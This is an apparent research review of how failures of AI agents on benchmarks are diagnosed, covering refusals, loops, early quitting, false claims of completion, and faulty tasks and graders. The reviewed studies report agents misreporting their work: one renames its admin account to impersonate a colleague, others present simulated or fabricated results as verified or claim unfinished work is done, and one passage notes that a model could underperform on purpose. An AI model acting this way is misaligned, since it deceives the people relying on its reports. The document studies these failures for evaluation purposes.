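They illustrate the method with an agent in a simulated software company that needs to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent is logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renames its own account "Alex Turner", sends the question to someone else, and reports for the next 81 turns that it is still waiting for a reply. A reviewer could label the waiting as step repetition or as a failure to know when to stop. A loop detector would have ended the wait, but the agent would still have asked the wrong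 person. The failure began when the agent renamed its account instead of looking Alex up in the directory.

The study covers 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. Of these, 88 come from Who&When, a public collection in which people have labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, the one whose correction would have avoided the failure. For the new annotation, a separate instance of Anthropic's Claude read each transcript and filled in 38 fields. Wang, Wen and colleagues have no figures for agreement between human annotators, so the details need caution. As a partial check, they compared the step Claude chose as the origin of each failure with the decisive step people had labelled. The two steps were at most one apart in 59% of the Who&When runs. In 37 of the 88, Claude chose an earlier step, usually because a plan already contained the mistaken assumption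 on which the agent later acted.

Claude classified 42% of the origins as wrong decisions made with adequate information and 26% as fabrications. In some of the fabrications, an agent gave a tool a placeholder instead of a real access key, and the tool reported success anyway. Only 12 of the 95 runs began with a fault in the interface, the environment or the original brief. The other 83 are not necessarily capability failures, because a wrong decision may reflect a habit that one general instruction would correct, and a fault outside the agents can end a run that began to go wrong for another reason.

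In 72% of the failed runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. One agent whose job was to check results noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported those gyms as verified. The agent in the electricity meter example did much the same with its March total. Missing information can't fully explain a failure when the evidence was available, but it is unclear whether the model was unable to use the evidence or would have used it if something had prompted it to look.

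Claude judged that an independent reviewer of this evidence could have found the error in 74% of the runs. If adding such a reviewer were simple and helped on most tasks, many of these failures would be spurious under METR's definition. But Wang, Wen and colleagues didn't rerun any agents with a reviewer, and there is some reason to doubt that one would have helped. In 31% of the runs, an agent or tool flagged something wrong, but the response never fully removed the error. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the underlying mistaken belief.

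The study's firmest finding came from a text search of all 184 Who&When runs, so it didn't depend on Claude's judgement. Of these runs, 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-crafted team in which an orchestrator directs several specialised agents. In 26 of the 58 (45%), the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator and crashed the run. In 25 of these cases, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25, most often the web-browsing agent. MAST has no label for such a crash, and a label that names the responsible agent can't represent it either.

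Under METR's scheme, a crash like this is an infrastructure bug, so any failure it caused is spurious, but it may not have caused all 26 failures. In eight of the runs that Claude annotated, a harness fault followed an earlier, independent error that also contributed to the failure. Without the fault, those agents might have finished and still given wrong answers.

### Sorting the labels

Wang, Wen and colleagues also gave the same runs MAST labels, which shows how much a symptom reveals about its origin. In the 22 runs with premature termination, the original faults fell into 11 combinations of when the fault occurred and what it affected. Eight of the faults were wrong decisions, four were interface faults and three were fabrications. The 44 runs with incorrect verification also had varied origins, which were 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications, six garbled handoffs between agents, four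 misread observations and two defective briefs.

The table applies METR's definitions to labels from the four taxonomies. The entries are examples of what a reviewer might find behind each label.

| Label | Spurious | Capability | Tradeoff | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature termination (MAST) | The agent gives up with plenty of budget left, or a crash ends the run | The agent can't recognise unfinished work, even after a reminder to check | The agent drops a promising approach after one error | The transcript gives no reason for the ending |
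| Step repetition (MAST) | A general reminder breaks the loop | The agent can't find another approach | Less repetition would harm tasks that need repeated checks | The repetition may have done no harm |
| Incorrect verification (MAST) | A tool times out without an error message | The model can't spot the mistake | Stricter checks would exhaust the budget on other tasks | A working check might or might not have exposed the mistake |
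| Environment (Wang, Bai and colleagues) | The terminal dies | The agent can't interpret a clear error message | The browser leaves out part of one page | The agent's own command may have jammed the terminal |
| Instruction (Wang, Bai and colleagues) | The task leaves a key term undefined | The model can't understand clear but complex wording | Reading instructions more literally would harm other tasks | Reviewers disagree about whether the wording was clear |
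| Memory limitation (Wang, Bai and colleagues) | A bug deletes text that would have fitted | The agent can't manage without an elaborate memory system | Keeping more old text leaves too little room for new text | The transcript doesn't show what the scaffold removed |
| Monitoring failure (TRACE) | One standing instruction to track progress works on nearly all tasks | The agent loses track even with that instruction | More monitoring slows down simple tasks | Nobody has tried such an instruction |
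| Fabrication (Wang, Wen and colleagues) | A general rule against unsourced claims prevents it | The model can't tell what it knows from what it is guessing | The rule blocks useful estimates on other tasks | The transcript omits the source of the claim |

Premature termination can be either kind of failure. Suppose three agents stop halfway through the same task. One crashes, another gives up with most of its tokens unused, and the third wrongly believes it has finished and can't find the gap even when the scaffold tells it to check again. The first two failures are spurious and the third is probably a capability failure, but a count of premature terminations would not distinguish them.

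We therefore need two more pieces of information to infer much about capability from a symptom label. One is whether the cause lies in the model, the scaffold, the task or the infrastructure. *BenchTrace* (2026) partly provides this by separating system failures, which come from constraints of the environment or interface, from bad strategy and incorrect actions.

Knowing where the fault lies is enough only when a bug clearly caused the failure. METR usually counts a refusal as spurious even though it comes from the model, and a browser that omits part of one page as a tradeoff even though the fault is in the scaffold. Reviewers therefore also need to determine whether a general fix exists. A checklist in *AgentRx* (2026) has a similar question about whether the agent's plan would be feasible and correct if the obstacle were gone. A yes suggests that the obstacle mattered, but the reviewer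 still has to find out whether removing it would help on other tasks.

Reviewers also need a way to leave the cause open. *Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes the label "Other / unresolved" for runs whose transcript isn't enough to distinguish reliably between possible causes. An evaluator could use a similar label when nobody knows whether a general fix exists. Unless someone has tried a fix, or has seen it work on similar failures, "undetermined" is usually the most accurate classification.

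## Are refusals, loops, giving up and early declarations of completion limits of capability?

Even when nothing in the set-up has broken, an agent may refuse the task, repeat an action that doesn't work, give up, or announce that it has finished when it hasn't. METR's scheme treats most of these behaviours as disposition failures, and a new prompt or a small change to the scaffold often removes them. But an agent that lacks a skill the task requires may also end its run by repeating itself, apologising or claiming success.

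The UK AI Security Institute counted several of these behaviours in its early study of 6,390 runs on security tasks. It tested nine models released between February 2024 and May 2025 by two developers (called A and B in the study). Each model attempted 71 puzzles, from novice to expert level, ten times. The agent had a command line, Python, two tools for analysing compiled programs and a tool for submitting the hidden flag. A run ended only when the agent submitted the right flag, overflowed its context window or used 2.5 million tokens. Agents could submit any number of wrong flags, and whenever a model replied without calling a tool, the scaffold prompted it to continue. An agent therefore couldn't end a run by quitting, and some transcripts contain hundreds of refusals.

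The researchers first read a sample of failed transcripts from ten tasks. They then followed up on what they noticed with keyword searches, counts of messages and tool calls, and scans in which GPT-4.1 searched individual messages for particular statements. They spot-checked the scans but didn't measure their accuracy.

### Refusals

A plain refusal is easy to recognise. About 30% of model B4's transcripts were unusually long, at around 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages in them were apologies for being unable to comply. It usually typed these apologies into the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. A keyword search also found refusals in 10% of the transcripts of B5, developer B's newest model. 31% of B5's transcripts contained a warning about the developer's usage policy.

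A model usually learns to refuse during safety training, whereas a policy warning can come from a separate filter that the developer runs alongside the model. Neither a refusal nor a warning shows that the model lacks a skill. B5 solved 55% of the puzzles at least once despite the warnings, so that figure is best treated as a minimum.

How much the refusals lowered B4's score depends on how they were spread across the tasks. The institute reported the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. If B4 had refused a random 30% of its attempts, the chance of it refusing all ten attempts at a given task would be 0.3^10, or about six in a million. It would have made around seven real attempts at most tasks, so the refusals would have lowered its score only a little. If it instead refused every attempt at 30% of the tasks, it could not have solved any of those tasks.

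The institute seems to have had the second possibility in mind, since it said it couldn't comment on B4's ability on the one-third of tasks that the model didn't attempt. A small sample of ten failed attempts, each at a different task that no model solved, is some evidence for it too. B4 hardly used the command line or Python in seven of them, and we would expect about three if it refused at random.

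To learn whether a model could have done a task it refused, an evaluator has to get it to try. Rewording the task may be enough, or this may need a version of the model with less safety training. If the model then solves the puzzle, the refusal was spurious; otherwise the evaluator has an ordinary failure to explain. The institute didn't do this experiment. It said B4 might have achieved a much higher pass rate, but its data don't show which problems a different prompt or scaffold would have fixed. A model could also fail on purpose without saying so, and a search for apologies would miss that.

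### Loops

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, Kwa, West and colleagues checked failed runs for loops by hand. They randomly sampled 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's o1, and put each in exactly one category.

| Category | What the agent did | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or tool choice | Made a plan that looked unworkable, or chose tools that wouldn't do the job | 4 | 6 |
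| Incorrect mental maths or reasoning | Made a mistake at a crucial step that caused the run to fail | 6 | 7 |
| Premature task abandonment | Stopped partway and submitted a nonsensical answer, or submitted a solution without checking it | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating failed actions | Kept doing something that made no progress, without trying another approach | 12 | 2 |
| Other | | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 31 | 32 |

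Loops accounted for 39% of GPT-4's failures but only 6% of o1's. Kwa and colleagues take this as evidence that newer models adapt better to their mistakes. The difference is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the models also ran in different scaffolds. GPT-4 proposed one command at a time. At each step, o1 proposed six commands, three based on a plan and three that ignored it, and then scored them, and its scaffold ran the one with the highest score. This procedure should break many loops by itself. If GPT-4 had stopped looping and started succeeding in o1's scaffold, those failures would count as spurious, but the paper reports no runs of GPT-4 in that scaffold.

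In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 Turbo misplaced a backslash in a Python file and repeatedly tried to fix the resulting error, without understanding it, until it gave up. On the same task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also made several bad edits but then rewrote the whole file. A general instruction to start afresh after two failed repairs might have gotten GPT-4 Turbo out of the loop. If the model had made the same mistake in the new file, the loop would look more like it was caused by something the model didn't know.

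Loops can also be hard to detect automatically. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside et al., 2026) tested agents on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps and a limit of 50 steps per task. One rule flagged any run with at least three near-identical actions in a row. It also caught agents that were harmlessly scrolling through a long page or tapping two buttons close together, so the paper didn't use it to classify the failures of the five frontier models. The rule did work for Qwen3.5, a smaller open model whose loops were unmistakable, and flagged 60 of its 119 failures. When asked to set an alarm for 6:45, for example, the agent swiped down on the time picker 38 times in a row.

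Scrolling down a page and swiping uselessly at a time picker look the same in a list of actions. To tell them apart, a reviewer (or a better rule) also has to look at the tool outputs and check whether the screen changes in a way that helps.

Some of Qwen3.5's trouble came from the interface. When Jang and colleagues gave it commands written for each app, such as one for logging food, its success rate rose from 12.8% to 24.8%. In one task, the agent had got stuck in a filter menu and used all 50 steps without booking a restaurant. With the new commands, it made the booking in 17 steps. Jang and colleagues don't report how many loops disappeared, and the commands aren't a simple, general fix, because someone had to write them for each app. The commands also spare the agent the work of operating a touchscreen. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model can use a phone should count trouble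 with the touchscreen as a missing capability, while one interested in the model's planning can treat the touchscreen as a poor tool.

Loops now seem to be a minor problem among stronger models. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) tested models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. Repetition almost never took up more than 2% of a model's effort.

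### Giving up

An agent that gives up usually works for a while before it stops trying. In the UK AI Security Institute's transcripts, models A1, B2 and B3 eventually declared some tasks impossible, asked the user for help, or gave the user instructions instead of carrying them out. In a sample of unsolved tasks, between 20% and 60% of the messages from B1, B2 and B3 contained such statements. In one message, B2 thanked the user for taking part and ended with "goodbye!", although no user was there.

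Tool calls tended to stop when these long farewells began. Models B1, B2 and B3 called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the scaffold expected a call in every one. In the AI Security Institute's shorter account of the study, two agents were below 50%. Some of the calls were of little use, since 80% of B1's were flag submissions.

The institute's system prompt already told the agents to work without user input and to be tenacious, and the scaffold repeated the message whenever a model stopped calling tools. The older models still gave up, although the institute thought different wording might have raised their tool-call rates. The reminders also filled up the context window, which may have made matters worse. The two newest models, A4 and B5, hardly ever gave up in the scanned transcripts. This improvement came within about a year, but we can't tell whether the newer models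 had gained skill or a better habit.

A reviewer can sometimes learn more by checking the reason an agent gives for quitting. Model A1 quit one task, saying it had no access to the program it was supposed to analyse. If the program was missing, the task was broken, but if other agents found it in the same environment, A1 didn't search well enough. A reviewer can also look at what an agent writes after a reminder. An agent that responds with a new idea had stopped too soon, while one that keeps repeating the same summary may have run out of ideas.

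In Kwa and colleagues' sample, premature abandonment accounted for half of o1's failures and about a quarter of GPT-4's. They suggest that o1 may have given up more often because the tasks it failed were harder, since it solved more tasks overall, or that early abandonment may be a quirk of o1. If the tasks were too hard, o1 may have stopped because it didn't know how to continue, whereas evaluators might be able to remove a quirk. The gap between the models is only about twice its standard error, so it may be partly due to chance. Comparing the two models on tasks that both failed would help to separate the explanations.

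The category is also broad. It includes agents that submit nonsense, don't check a plausible answer, or submit before looking at all the relevant code. Under METR's guidelines, a missing check would count as a spurious failure if the agent had plenty of tokens left. An agent that can't tell which code is relevant has a more serious problem.

Some early stops don't seem to be limits of capability. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of agents on research tasks, describes a run that lasted four turns and about 65 seconds. The model, Qwen3.7-Max, wrote down a hypothesis, announced that it was ready for its next instruction and stopped without running any experiments. It scored zero. The agent seems to have believed that someone was there to reply, which is one of METR's standard examples of a spurious failure. Telling it in the prompt that nobody would reply might well have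 kept it working.

Instructing an agent never to ask for help would do harm in other settings. *OSWORLD 2.0* includes a simulated user who can supply missing information, and some agents fail because they don't ask. In one task, weaker agents submitted an incomplete application instead of requesting the missing financial evidence. Telling the agent truthfully whether a user is available should work in both settings.

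Agents can also persist for too long. *BAGEN* (2026) asked models during a run whether they could still finish within their budget. In runs that eventually failed, models predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and this rate dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. A scaffold that never lets an agent stop would waste even more effort on such runs, though this matters little if the evaluator only cares about the score.

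### Declaring the task finished

Agents that stop early can differ widely in how much of the task they have completed. Jang and colleagues used step count and score to sort 422 failures by the five frontier models in *iOSWorld*. In 51% of the failures, the agent used all 50 steps. They divided the remaining runs by score, classifying those that met at least 67% of the task's criteria as premature stops (23% of all failures) and those that met fewer as giving up (26%).

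In one case, GPT-5.4 stopped prematurely after eight steps with a score of 0.80. It had correctly reported a taxi's fare and arrival time but never pressed the final button to request the taxi. Claude Opus 4.6 abandoned a plan for a game day after 44 steps with a score of 0.65, so the rule classed this as giving up.

The rule is easy to apply, but it measures progress rather than the reason for stopping. An agent that has met most of the criteria may still have stopped because it couldn't do the rest. Tasks have an average of 8.4 criteria, so meeting one more would typically have moved the Opus run into the other category. The automated judge agreed with people on 86% of individual criteria, so some runs near the boundary are probably misclassified.

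A more direct approach is to stop agents from finishing early and see whether they do better. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to reproduce 20 machine learning papers from scratch, with up to 12 hours for each. In the basic scaffold, an agent could end its run at any time. All the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often finished early, claiming that they had either completed the work or met a problem they couldn't solve.

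The researchers then built a second scaffold, which removed the option to finish early and used new prompts that encouraged the model to work piece by piece. Each score below is the average percentage of the grading criteria that a model met, weighted by importance.

| Model | Could finish early | Couldn't finish early, with new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6 | 8.5 |
| o1 | 13.2 | 24.4 |
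| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0 | 16.1 |

The score of o3-mini more than tripled and o1's nearly doubled, so a good part of their poor performance didn't reflect a fixed limit. This also gives some support to the idea that o1 abandoned tasks in METR's sample partly out of habit. But o1's performance was still limited. When Starace and colleagues let it run for 36 hours, it reached only 26.0%, and on four papers where they tracked its progress over time, it made most of that progress in the first hour.

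Claude's score fell by about five points. It had rarely finished early, so it had little to gain from losing the option to do so, and the new prompts may have suited it badly. Starace and colleagues suspect that Claude might have beaten o1 if they had removed the option and kept the original prompts, but they didn't test this. Because they changed both at once, we also can't tell how much of o1's improvement came from the extra working time.

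METR's definition depends on whether a fix works on nearly all tasks, but *PaperBench* shows that a fix may also need to suit the model. Claude scored higher than o1 with the first scaffold but lower with the second. Similarly, in *iOSWorld*, when agents received a text description of the screen as well as an image, Claude Opus 4.6's success rate rose from 26% to 52%, while GPT-5.4 Mini's fell from 26% to 16%. It therefore makes sense to try several scaffolds with each model and use whichever works best. Evaluators should choose the scaffold using separate practice tasks, since picking the best of several results on the test itself would reward luck.

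### Do current models still stop too early?

Newer models do better on *PaperBench*. *AgentTime* (2026) reports scores of 40.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 35.1% for Claude Fable 5.1, although these come from at most nine runs per model under different conditions. But agents still stop early. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 665 runs by seven models on AutoLab, a set of research and engineering tasks. The agent chose to stop in 66% of the runs, at a median of 32% of the time allowed. It claimed the work was complete at the end of about 87% of these runs and mentioned time in only 3%.

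Agents that stopped early often had more to gain. Zheng and colleagues compared each stopped run with runs by the same model on the same task that had a similar score at that point but continued. The continuing runs gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on average by the deadline, and 7.2 points on a second benchmark, FrontierSWE. Those runs may have had better prospects in ways the score didn't show, so the stopped agents might not have gained as much.

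Zheng and colleagues also used the recorded runs to estimate how scores would change if the scaffold started a fresh attempt whenever an agent quit, and kept the best result. Scores would rise by 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE. Models that left the most time unused would gain the most, with GPT-5.5 gaining 13.4 points. The rule is simple and works across many tasks, so the points it recovers look like spurious losses. But a fresh attempt also gives the agent another chance to get lucky, and the researchers didn't make any stopped agent continue its original run.

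Even the strongest models end runs themselves before time runs out. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models engineering tasks with limits of 4 to 18 hours, and 91% of the runs ended when the agent submitted its final work. GPT-6 Astra used 95% of its time on average, Claude Fable 5.2 used 86% and Claude Opus 5.5 used 75%. When the researchers varied the limits, the Claude models stopped after about the same share of the time allowed, and their scores rose with longer limits. If they had stopped on the shorter runs because they could make no further progress, extra time shouldn't have raised their scores. Their stopping point seems to depend at least partly on the limit, which an evaluator can change.

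The agents also overestimated their scores on test cases they couldn't see, by an average of 21 points. An agent that overrates its work has less reason to keep working. By METR's criteria, an error that mostly goes in one direction may be spurious. But Cole and colleagues didn't report whether an instruction could correct the overestimates, so the models may be unable to judge their work any better.

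Other evidence points more clearly to a missing skill. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents act as advocates for patients, 32% of the 717 final summaries that clearly claimed success came from runs that hadn't achieved all the required outcomes. Most incomplete runs ended before the limit of 150 actions. When two of the models were given a safe plan, they could usually carry it out, so their main difficulty was finding one. Because a plan for a particular case is task-specific help, many of these failures would count as capability failures under METR's scheme, even though the agents stopped early.

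The failure analysis in *OSWORLD 2.0* gives a similarly mixed picture. Its best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, completed only 20.6% of the tasks but earned 54.8% of the available partial credit. The researchers found that agents could usually click, type and write code well enough. They failed in five other ways:

- They missed or lost information, for instance when a new chat message changed the rules for a purchase order.
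- They acted too slowly for a changing screen, such as one with a moving pop-up.
- They misunderstood specialised material such as engineering drawings.
- They didn't check their work, or noticed a mistake and left it.
- They forgot details over hundreds of steps.

Skipped checks are the failures most likely to be spurious, since a scaffold can require a check before every submission. In one task, an agent read the rules for an expense claim, compared the bank charges and then submitted the form without checking that the fields were right. But a required check won't help an agent that notices a mistake and fails to act on it. All the models spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from and repairing errors. Forgetting details looks more like a capability failure. More steps alone didn't help GPT-5.5, which completed about 14% of the tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps.

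How often agents stop early also depends on the limits they face. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), 79% of unresolved runs timed out, a smaller share exited early, and 3% failed because of harness errors. Preventing early exits would have changed few of these results. A longer time limit might have changed more, but the runs that timed out had low average scores, between 0.10 and 0.35 depending on the model. These scores suggest that many of the agents would have needed much more time, or better ways of using it.

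## How often do broken tasks, tools and graders cause the failure?

An agent can do everything right and still score zero because a package is missing, the instructions are ambiguous, the answer key is wrong, the grader is too strict, or the run crashes. Researchers have measured how often this happens on several benchmarks, but they count different things. Some report the share of faulty tasks, some the share of failed runs that contain an error, and some the points that a correction adds to the score.

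### Missing tools and packages

A missing tool usually leaves an error message. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) gives a language model a rubric that lists signs such as refused connections, time-outs, broken logins and web addresses that no longer exist. A single error is enough for a score of 2 out of 3, but a run gets a 3 only if the agent failed because it often or always lacked a tool it needed. *BixBench3* (2026), a benchmark for computational biology, has a similar label for agents that couldn't get the required software or files to work, which also applies only if the problem blocked the analysis. The label doesn't distinguish between software that was impossible to install and software the agent didn't know how to install.

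Some labels for agent errors sound like external causes. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) reports "tool failure" in 95.4% of the runs that didn't pass, but the tools worked. The agents had left out entries in a calendar, email account or similar program, or put them in the wrong place.

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) distinguished tool-use failures, which are mostly mistakes in calling a tool, from environmental barriers, such as a crashing browser, a missing package or a search engine that limits the number of requests. They used GPT-5 to search 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks for both kinds of problem. The table gives the share of failed and successful runs that contained each.

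| Benchmark | Tool-use failure, failed runs | Tool-use failure, successful runs | Barrier, failed runs | Barrier, successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 32% | 25% | 56% | 2% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 98% | 100% | 44% | 28% |
| CORE-Bench (reproducing papers) | 90% | 84% | 40% | 11% |

Agents rarely solved a whole SciCode task, so "successful" there means that they passed at least one part.

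Tool-use failures were almost as common in successful runs as in failed ones, so most of them probably didn't decide the result. Kirgis and colleagues cite this study and another for the claim that tool errors account for more than 50% of failed tasks in many evaluations. This study's figures don't support that claim, because they count the failed runs that contained an error, not the runs that failed because of one.

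Barriers are more plausible causes, since they were much more common in failed runs than in successful ones. But the large difference on AssistantBench is partly due to how the rubric defined a barrier. A run counted as having one if it ended without a final answer, unless the agent had reached the step limit or kept repeating a failed action, and a run without an answer can hardly succeed. On CORE-Bench, the rubric covered only "impassable" obstacles, yet GPT-5 flagged one in 11% of the successful runs, so either the agents got past them or GPT-5 was wrong. Kapoor and colleagues had people check samples of GPT-5's flags for other rubrics, but not for these two. Barriers probably caused fewer failures than the 40% to 56% in which GPT-5 found them.

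Removing a suspected obstacle gives better evidence of whether it caused the failure. Kirgis and colleagues mention that researchers at Transluce, an AI research organisation, improved performance on a cybersecurity evaluation by 10% just by installing Python packages that the default scaffold lacked.

### Ambiguous instructions and wrong answer keys

Faulty instructions or reference answers usually don't trigger an error message. The agent interprets the task reasonably, finishes normally and scores zero. A reviewer can notice the problem only by comparing the instructions, the agent's answer and the reference answer.

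Conflicting instructions can have the same effect. AssistantBench required agents to return a blank answer if they couldn't find the information, while the scaffold required them to return an answer and set a separate field to "false". According to Kapoor and colleagues, some models therefore explained why they were abstaining, and the grader treated the explanation as an attempted answer.

Kirgis and colleagues carried out the most detailed audit of such faults, on τ-Bench Airline. In this benchmark, the agent handles customer service for an airline. It talks to a customer played by another language model, looks up and changes reservations in a database, and has to follow a policy document. The audit covered 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, running in a simple scaffold.

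Kirgis and colleagues began with two warning signs: a success rate below 5% across all agents, and a task on which more capable models failed relatively more often. Stronger models should do better on a task that is merely difficult, so their doing worse suggests that the answer key penalises good work.

They used these suspicious tasks to write a rubric, then gave it to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 along with the policy, the answer key and the transcripts of failed runs. The rubric has the judge ask the following questions in order:

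1. Did the agent clearly break the written policy?
2. Did it ignore what the customer asked for, in a way that ambiguity can't explain?
3. Does the answer key contradict the policy or the database, or accept only one of several reasonable interpretations?

A judge could attribute a failure to the benchmark only if it answered no to the first two questions and yes to the third, and it had to cite evidence from the transcript. GPT-5 flagged 35 of the 50 tasks and Claude flagged 33. Kirgis and colleagues then checked the tasks by hand and settled on 25. A team at Amazon had independently flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were the same.

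The 25 faulty tasks fall into three groups:

- In nine, the answer key conflicts with the policy. One requires the agent to cancel a basic economy ticket although the customer doesn't meet the conditions.
- In eight, the instructions are ambiguous. One refers to a "wasted" certificate without defining the term, and in another the simulated customer departs from the script and books a new flight.
- Eight have database or grading errors. In one, the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changes only the price.

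In the first group, an agent that follows the rules fails and one that breaks them may pass, so these tasks can also produce false successes.

The audit measured performance with pass^5, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of five attempts at the same task. If an agent succeeds in c of n recorded runs, the estimate for that task is

C(c, 5) / C(n, 5)

where C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five runs from n. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. With eight successes in ten runs, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five contain only successes, which gives 22%. The measure suits customer service, where a company needs consistent results, but it also magnifies occasional faults. If a simulated customer departs from the script in one run out of five and an otherwise perfect agent fails as a result, its pass^5 on that task is 0.8^5, or 33%.

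When Kirgis and colleagues excluded the 25 faulty tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The benchmark has 50 tasks, so the agents must have averaged 1.6% on the faulty half. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the original benchmark understated the agents' capability by about half.

That conclusion goes a little too far, because the two scores come from different sets of tasks. Nobody repaired the faulty tasks and ran the agents on them again. If the agents had scored 20% on repaired versions, their overall score would have been 30%, and if they had scored 60%, it would have been 50%. The search for faults also started with low-scoring tasks, so it was more likely to find faults that make agents fail than faults that let them pass. The 40.0% is a more meaningful score than the 20.8%, but it measures performance only on the 25 sound tasks, and we can't infer from it how the agents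 would have done on a corrected set of 50.

### Graders that reject correct work

An over-strict grader is easiest to recognise when the log includes its output. The agent's work looks right, but the grader reports a mismatch in a number, a name or a format. In the electricity meter example, the mismatch was in the third decimal place. Without the grader's output, a reviewer may see no reason why the run failed.

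CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce results from scientific papers using the original code and data. Its developers ran each task by hand three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval calculated from their three results. This allowed for random variation, but when a program gave the same result every time, the interval left no room for rounding differences. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the benchmark's team, faults of this kind and unclear questions affected eight tasks. The team regraded the agent's answers to these as correct and removed a ninth task, which depended on a dataset that was no longer online.

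The changes raised the agent's score on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard from 77.78% to 95.5%. These scores correspond to 35 of 45 tasks and 42 of 44, so the agent failed ten tasks before the correction and two afterwards. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% in the benchmark's standard scaffold, so moving it to Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding scaffold, had raised its score more than the grading changes did.

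METR had a similar problem with HCAST, one of the task collections behind its time horizons. Kirgis and colleagues report that a scoring bug led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. They don't say whether this means 16% of the score, 16 percentage points or 16% of the time horizon, so the figure is hard to compare with the one for CORE-Bench.

The largest audits concern programming. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bugs and feature requests from open-source projects, and grades each solution with tests that the agent can't see. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks:

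- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and insisted on details the task didn't require. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails with an import error.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the task didn't mention. One task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests also cover two other bugs.
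- The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed. About 82 tasks were faulty, or 16% of the whole benchmark, and there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so the faulty tasks could have accounted for most of the remaining failures. But some models passed faulty tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently because it had seen the projects or the solutions in training. In one case, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task didn't specify.

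OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 of the benchmark's 731 tasks broken (27.4%), while human engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate was about 30%. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. This is possible partly because some broken tasks have tests that are too lenient, which the engineers considered the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. The share of broken tasks therefore differs from the share of false failures, and correcting the faults could lower some scores.

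Sometimes the grader doesn't run. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examined results for the same airline benchmark on Kapoor and colleagues' Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The benchmark grades a conversation only if the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. Generalist, the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold, often sent a closing message and exited before either happened. As a result, the benchmark graded only 51% of Generalist's runs, compared with 98% for a scaffold written for the benchmark, and the leaderboard recorded the ungraded runs as failures.

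The ungraded runs end with a message to the customer after a median of nine actions, far below the step limit, so a reviewer could easily conclude by mistake that the agent gave up early. When Liu graded these runs, the Generalist's accuracy on 41 tasks rose from 30% to 43%, which closed its gap with the specialised scaffold.

However, most of the extra passes came from tasks in which the agent only has to look something up. The benchmark passes any run on these tasks that leaves the database unchanged, so a pass doesn't always show skill. On tasks that require a change to the database, accuracy rose only from 28% to 33%. Those extra passes are better evidence of skill, since the agents made the required changes themselves.

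### Resource limits and crashes

A run that reaches a limit usually stops in the middle of the work, with the token or step count at its maximum. A crash may leave an error from the harness, or the transcript may just end. Neither a limit nor a crash proves that the agent would otherwise have succeeded.

How often crashes cause failures seems to depend heavily on the system. Harness errors accounted for 3% of unresolved runs in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, while content filters crashed 45% of the Magentic-One runs in Who&When. Evaluators also repair many breakdowns before publishing results. METR says the roughly 1,000 runs in a time-horizon evaluation should in theory take about a day, but it often has to restart runs because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. It also checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens.

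Another option is to leave out tasks that won't run. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. This avoids counting infrastructure problems as model failures, but it makes the score on the full benchmark somewhat uncertain. A model that solved 70% of the 477 tasks would score between 66.8% and 71.4% on all 500, depending on how it did on the missing 23.

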